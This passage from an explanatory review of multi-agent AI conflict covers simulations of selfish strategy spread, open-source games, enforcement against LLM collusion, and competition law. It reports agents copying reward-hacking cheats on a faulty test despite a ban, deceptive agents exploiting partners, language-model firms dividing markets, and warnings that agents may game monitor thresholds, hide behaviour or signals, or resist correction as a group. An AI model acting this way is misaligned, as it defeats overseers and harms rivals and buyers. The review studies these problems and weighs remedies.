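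A stricter rule would be to contribute only if everybody contributed in the last round. This discourages free riding, because a single free rider ends all contributions, but a single mistake ends them too. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, a group of four gets through a round without a mistake 96% of the time, and a group of 64 only 53% of the time. Under a more lenient rule, contributions can continue after a mistake, but a few players can also free-ride without penalty. In the public goods game, the collective strategies that Gemini wrote came closest to requiring all three opponents in a group of four to contribute, while those that Claude and GPT wrote were closer to requiring just one.

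Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a random group of four has a one-in-eight chance of meeting only collective partners, while in a group of 64 the chance is almost zero. Willis and colleagues think this is why collective strategies survived better in small groups. Contributors also lose less in small groups, since each gets back more of what it puts in.

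Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict between cooperative results in pairs and selfish results in groups, but does not settle whether the copying rule or group size explains it. The comparison between groups of four and 64 used the same copying rule throughout, which suggests that group size is the explanation. Group size may not explain all of the difference, because the studies also used different games and instructions, and most users ended up selfish in two of the three games even in groups of four.

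Letting agents exchange messages can help cooperation in one game and reward deception in another. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested agents running Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, with neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between pairs, messages helped. Replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common, usually led to a benevolent population, and the deceptive type died out. The paper also tested a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or did the cleaning that kept apples growing. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while its partners' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. An agent in a pair can stop cooperating with a liar, but a liar in the group still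 gets its share of the apples that everyone else's cleaning produces.

### Agents that read each other's code

An agent might not need to learn from experience if it could read its rival's program before playing. It could then cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return. Game theorists call such contests open-source games. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither side can gain by replacing its own program.

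In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs, play ten rounds and then rewrite the programs. Each pair repeated this cycle ten times. One type of agent had instructions simply to maximise its payoff. A second had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third could deceive where it helped. The researchers then used the payoffs to calculate which type would spread.

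In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix would decide the outcome. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In this game, the plain payoff maximisers took over any population that started out mixed. Visible code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. How much it helped is unclear, because the experiments compared different instructions but never hid the code.

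Reading a strategy's code is also an imperfect way to predict its behavior. In a separate test, Kimi K2 read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. It was right 87% of the time when it reasoned step by step, so a misleading program might still fool it. In the games, programs examined their rival's code most in the first round and relied more on the rival's past moves after that.

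### When agents copy one another

Agents can also copy behaviour directly from each other, without any change by their owners. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the tests. Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

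Approval encouraged copying, but agents also copied cheats without it. In one test, 81 of 84 agents cheated when the record included "accepted" and "rejected" labels, and 74 of 84 cheated when the labels were removed. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. These agents often copied strategies that had failed, which should become less common under the Moran process or the Fermi rule. They probably did so because they could see in the record how to get past a test that honest code could not pass.

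Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule, even though the planted agent was still cheating. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task, and it also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

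The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in mathematics. A platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Outside a controlled experiment, it is harder to measure how much one agent influences another. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents that found the hidden message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

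In all these cases, the agents cheated a grader rather than harming a rival. The experiments show that cheating can spread within hours through shared work, but they don't show that threats or sabotage would spread the same way.

### Would real users copy the winners?

The simulations assume that users can see what others earn. In practice, owners may not even know whether their own agent did well, and Anthropic's employees hardly noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices. Poor information should make users respond less to differences in payoff, which corresponds to a lower β. When Willis and colleagues reduced β to 0.25, selfish users still made up 64% to 77% of the population in groups of 64, so the result doesn't depend on users reacting sharply. The simulations also leave out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and any wish to use a considerate agent, all of which would slow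 the change.

Random matching probably makes the simulations too pessimistic. Real agents often deal with the same partners again, and cooperative agents that could find each other would keep more of the benefits of cooperation. The simulated users also had no reputations, contracts or penalties. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need such institutions.

Fixed strategies could bias the results in either direction, because a program written in advance can neither negotiate nor invent a new way to cheat halfway through a game. Developers can also change strategies. In the collective risk dilemma with groups of 64, 80% of users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish instruction. If its developer changed how the model interprets that instruction, most of the population's strategies would change at once, without any copying.

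Early success can also be misleading. *CoopEval* (2026) gives examples of models that did well in a mixed population but fell behind as more successful types spread. A likely reason is that a strategy that depends on exploiting generous partners does worse as those partners become rarer.

### Selfishness and attacks

These studies show selfishness spreading rather than aggression. Players in the group games can't single out a rival, and even the "aggressive" strategies in the prisoner's dilemma defect mainly because it benefits them. The final welfare of 4% in the public goods game is also close to the 0% expected from self-interested players in a single round, so copying did not push users below that level.

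Whether copying would also spread attacks depends on what an attack wins. If attackers gain a share of the resource, as hawks do, they should multiply until fights cancel the gain. Suppose instead that an attack wins nothing, costs the attacker c and costs a randomly chosen rival h. The average payoff of the other N − 1 users falls by h/(N − 1), so the attacker comes out ahead of them only if

h > (N − 1)c.

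In a population of 512, an attack would have to do more than 511 times as much damage as the attacker's own loss to make the attacker look worth copying. Pure spite is therefore unlikely to spread when users compare themselves with a large population. But among three sellers who watch only each other's profits, the damage needs to be just over twice the attacker's loss.

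## Rules that limit escalation

When owners copy the most successful strategy, agents can become more selfish even though everyone would gain from restraint. Some restraint therefore has to come from outside the agents. Rules can determine who yields, ration a service's capacity, give agents a way to resolve disputes, or penalize bad conduct.

### Conventions about who yields

Two agents that want the same slot don't need to fight if both can see a signal that assigns it to one of them. Suppose they toss a coin. On heads, A plays hawk and B plays dove, and on tails they swap roles. Neither agent gains by disobeying if the other follows the coin. With V = 20 and C = 100, the agent assigned hawk gets 20, but would get only 10 by playing dove. The agent assigned dove gets nothing, but would lose 40 on average by playing hawk.

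Such an arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) traces to Aumann's work in 1974. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general condition. A signal recommends each combination of actions a with probability π(a), and no player i can gain by using a rule ξ that swaps some recommended actions for others:

Σ π(a) Rᵢ(ξ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ π(a) Rᵢ(a).

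Here Rᵢ is the player's payoff, aᵢ is its own recommended action, and a₋ᵢ is the actions of the others. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent.

The coin raises the average payoff from 8 to 10 by removing fights. When two agents meet without fighting, they receive 20 in total, an average of 10 each. At the ordinary hawk-dove equilibrium, 4% of meetings are fights that each destroy 100, which lowers each agent's average payoff by 2.

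A rule that the current holder keeps the resource has the same effect. The holder plays hawk and the newcomer plays dove, so an agent that is the holder half the time also averages 10. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) notes that the opposite rule, under which the holder always gives way, is equally efficient. It suggests that the ownership rule is more common in nature because small differences in the value of a territory, or in the owner's fighting ability, make learners more likely to adopt it. The difference may be large for computing jobs, because a job that loses its server halfway through wastes the work already done.

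The ownership rule can be unfair. An agent that never arrives first gets nothing, and it still can't gain by fighting. A coin toss shares the prize more evenly.

Both agents must also agree on who the holder is. If both believe they are the holder in a fraction d of meetings, they fight in those meetings and the average payoff is 10 − 50d. The rule loses its whole advantage once d reaches 4%, so a shared record of reservations matters as much as the rule.

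A convention cannot work when the damage from a fight is smaller than the value of the prize, because escalating is then better whatever the other agent does. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) shows that a correlated equilibrium never recommends an action that is always worse than another, so no signal can give a self-interested agent a reason to yield. In ClashBench, for example, many agents displaced tasks that already held the resource.

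### Sharing out capacity

A service can also allocate its slots itself. In the earlier example with seven agents and two slots, agents that each make a request with probability 2/7 overload the service in 32% of rounds. If the service instead draws two names each round, both slots are always filled and the service never overloads. Each agent's average payoff is then 0.29 per round, whereas self-interested agents choosing at random gain nothing on average. An agent that isn't drawn has no reason to make a request, because a third request would overload the service and reduce that agent's payoff by 1.

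Quotas are simpler but less flexible. If five agents share 20 units of computing power, a quota of 4 per agent wastes capacity when one agent needs 2 units and another needs 6. Quotas and lotteries also reward owners for running extra agents, so the service has to count owners rather than agents.

If a queue keeps each agent's place, agents have no reason to repeat a request 30 times a second. But if the queue serves whoever arrives first, agents will compete to submit their requests fastest. Budish and colleagues proposed that stock exchanges collect orders over a short interval and auction them together, so that being a few millionths of a second faster seldom matters.

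Under a congestion price, agents pay for what they request. In the earlier compute-sharing example, everyone's allocation shrinks once requests exceed 20 units in total. Suppose each unit received is worth 1 to an agent and the service charges 0.8 per unit requested. The table shows one agent's options when the other four request 4 units each.

| Request | Units received | Gain without a charge | Gain with a charge | Gain if the five agents share the revenue |
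|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | −0.8 | 3.0 |

The charge lowers the best request from 8 to 4. It has to be at least 0.6, or an agent would still gain by asking for slightly more than 4. If the agents share the revenue, the charge has to be at least 0.75, because each agent gets back a fifth of what it pays.

The charge benefits the agents only if the service returns the revenue or spends it on something they want, such as more capacity. If the service keeps the money, each agent gains 0.8, less than the 2 it gets when everyone requests 8 without a charge.

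Even a charge of a hundredth of a cent per request could stop flooding. Each accepted job in Anthropic's flooded queue would then have cost about $2, and an agent that sent 30 requests a second would have paid $10.80 an hour. However, charges favour owners with more money, and an agent told to finish at any cost may pay anyway. The compute-sharing experiment varied only the agents' prompts, so the effect of a charge on language models is still a prediction.

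### Forums, referral and permissions

Some agents fight only because they don't know that others have conflicting orders. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

Agents that use a forum also have to judge whom to believe. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped enough for the agent to work out which one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

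Groups can also ignore a member that has better information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and each agent also held private facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. In a dispute over a server, one agent might have discovered the decisive fact, such as that the others are only following different orders.

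Operators can require agents to stop and call a human when they find a rival using the same resource. Many agents in the server experiment did this unprompted, but a requirement would also cover those that settled the matter among themselves. This requirement suits rare disputes better than crowding, because nobody can judge 30 requests a second. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be open to human correction and still resist it as a group.

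Narrow permissions can limit escalation while relying less on an agent's judgement. A booking assistant needs to see a room's calendar, but it doesn't need permission to cancel other people's meetings. Withholding that permission prevents the aggressive move instead of punishing it. Agents can still crowd a service or fix prices using permissions they need for their work. The server experiment did not test narrower permissions.

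### Enforcement compared with a written ban

The best evidence on enforcement comes from a simulated market in which two firms, both run by language models, chose how much of two products to make. In this kind of market, called Cournot competition, prices fall as total output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) based the market on the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents divided the products between them.

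Two firms can each earn more by dividing a market than by competing in it. Suppose, using values from the earlier experiment, that each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Each product's price in dollars is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of that product. At the competitive equilibrium, both firms make both products, buyers pay about $63 a unit and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for $40, buyers pay $70 a unit and each firm earns $1,800 per round.

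A penalty deters self-interested firms if

pS ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected penalty, and π_C and π_N are the profits from colluding and competing. With the figures above, the penalty must be at least $356 per round if it is certain and $711 if its chance is one half.

The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The runs covered three pairs of identical models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the three possible mixed pairs. In the first regime, the agents only had to maximise long-run profit. The second added a notice to their prompts. The notice prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned the agents that they might be monitored.

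Under the third regime, a separate program monitored output and market shares using fixed thresholds and no language model. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Each round, the agents read a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to recover. The program did not interfere with the agents' production decisions except during suspensions.

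| | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The score combines how far each firm specialised in one product with how far one firm dominated each product. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs. The written ban had no consistent effect, as the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

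Enforcement did not deter every violation. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

The notices may explain part of the success, because they included instructions to diversify across products, which is almost exactly what the score rewards. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

The score can also miss collusion. If each firm made 30 units of both products, buyers would still pay $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than by competing. The score would be 0 because neither firm would specialise or dominate. The program also checked for firms whose output stayed too similar, so it might catch this scheme, but it could miss it if their output differed slightly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

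Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that drop may be due to the fines, and the main results do not measure what buyers gained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforcement can stop agents from dividing up a market when a written ban fails, but weaker evidence that enforcement lowers prices.

### Tests before release

Owners can also check an agent for problems before they deploy it. In a short game with few moves, they can test a strategy against every possible history, as Willis and colleagues did. An agent that writes messages and uses tools can face far too many situations to test them all, so owners have to rely on simulations.

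*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) tested how prompt wording affected two Google Gemini agents in a similar market. The agents divided the products completely after two rounds when told to make efficient decisions, but only partially, and after five rounds, when told to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics. Each set-up ran for only ten rounds, so the result is weak evidence that harmless wording speeds up collusion. It better supports the paper's proposal that firms simulate several versions of a prompt before using one.

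*Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* (2026), a memo to businesses from the law firm Paul, Weiss, also recommends testing prompts, along with adding explicit constraints against collusion. Firms should not rely on the constraints alone, given the evidence from the Cournot market.

Self-play, in which a model interacts only with copies of itself, is the easiest kind of simulation to run, but it doesn't show how different models behave together. In Lee's four-seller markets, two GPT-5 Nano agents were enough to stop prices from settling, whichever model the other two sellers used. A developer that tested only copies of its own model would not have found this.

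According to Anderson, the only tests with several agents reported in system cards as of August 2026 were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anderson also warns that using a model to watch for bad behaviour during training won't solve the problem if the behaviour still earns high rewards, because agents may learn to hide it.

### Peace that harms outsiders

A channel that lets agents make peace also lets them collude. Anthropic's agents used shared files to end their fight over a server, and its seller agents used a private channel to fix prices. Developers face a similar trade-off in training. Anderson expects agents that readily defer to a group to be more prone to collusion, and agents trained to compete to be more prone to conflict.

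Participants benefit from both good and bad settlements, so a remedy also has to be judged by its effect on third parties. When a convention ends the fights in the hawk-dove example, each agent gains 2 per meeting, and bystanders escape whatever harm the fights did. When four sellers in Lee's market move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, together they gain 0.48 per round. Buyers lose 0.66, by the standard formula for this kind of demand, so the change leaves buyers and sellers as a whole worse off.

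| Remedy | Evidence from language models | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Convention about who yields | Leader and follower labels failed to help identical copies in one test; the rest is theory | Agents that always arrive late |
| Quotas, lotteries and charges | Theory | Owners who can't afford a charge |
| Forums and private channels | Tested, with truces in some settings and price-fixing in others | Customers of the agents that talk |
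| Duty to call a human | Some agents called one unprompted, but the duty itself is untested | Users who need a quick decision |
| Narrow permissions | Theory | Users whose agents sometimes need wider powers |
| Monitoring and fines | Tested in 90 simulated markets | Firms that the monitor wrongly accuses |
| Tests before release | Tests reveal differences between models, but their effect on later conflict is unknown | Buyers, if owners test only for profit |

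Pricing agents can collude without communicating, so closing private channels would not be enough to prevent collusion. A narrower rule might let agents discuss who is using a server but forbid rival sellers from discussing prices. Operators could also keep records for outsiders to inspect, although agents may learn to hide signals in ordinary messages.

### The law on pricing algorithms

Competition law protects those outsiders, but its main rules against collusion apply only when there is an agreement or something close to one. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A price-fixing agreement is still illegal when software is used to carry it out.

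Jain and Kiran report that in March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice made this point in a hotel price-fixing case. The agencies' filing was an argument to a court, not a new rule. The Department of Justice also alleged that RealPage's software let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their rents. Both cases involve competitors using shared software. A law that requires an agreement is much harder to apply to agents that separately learn from public information to keep prices high.

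*Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) criticises American legislation on rent-setting software as fragmented and vague. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the New York City Council voted to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices. Such pricing is a separate issue from collusion because a single seller can do it alone.

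Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from restricting competition through agreements or concerted practices (looser forms of coordination). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how this applies to cooperation between competitors. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, firms may feed public data into pricing software, but pooling commercially sensitive data in a tool that competitors share could amount to collusion. Van Bael & Bellis (2023), another law firm, adds that a firm receiving such data would be liable only if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and intended to contribute to it. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that Article 101 leaves a gap when self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement.

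Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, may fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026) announces the first guidelines on how dominant firms may unlawfully exclude competitors, adopted on 3 September 2026. In them, the Commission accepts that firms can be dominant together through tacit coordination alone, provided they can reach a common understanding, observe one another, deter departures from that understanding, and withstand pressure from other competitors and customers. The Commission notes that algorithms can make the first two easier, and that their growing use may lead to more findings of joint dominance.

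Deterrence could be the hardest condition to apply to AI agents. The Commission doesn't need proof of a threat or actual retaliation, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent. But pricing agents can keep prices high without deterring anyone. Even if all four conditions hold, dominance is lawful unless it is abused. The guidelines cover conduct that excludes competitors, so high prices alone would not fall under them. The Commission says authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

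The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that, as of March 2026, European Commission officials had confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing but had made none public. Britain's competition authority can also open a market investigation without showing that the sellers agreed on anything.
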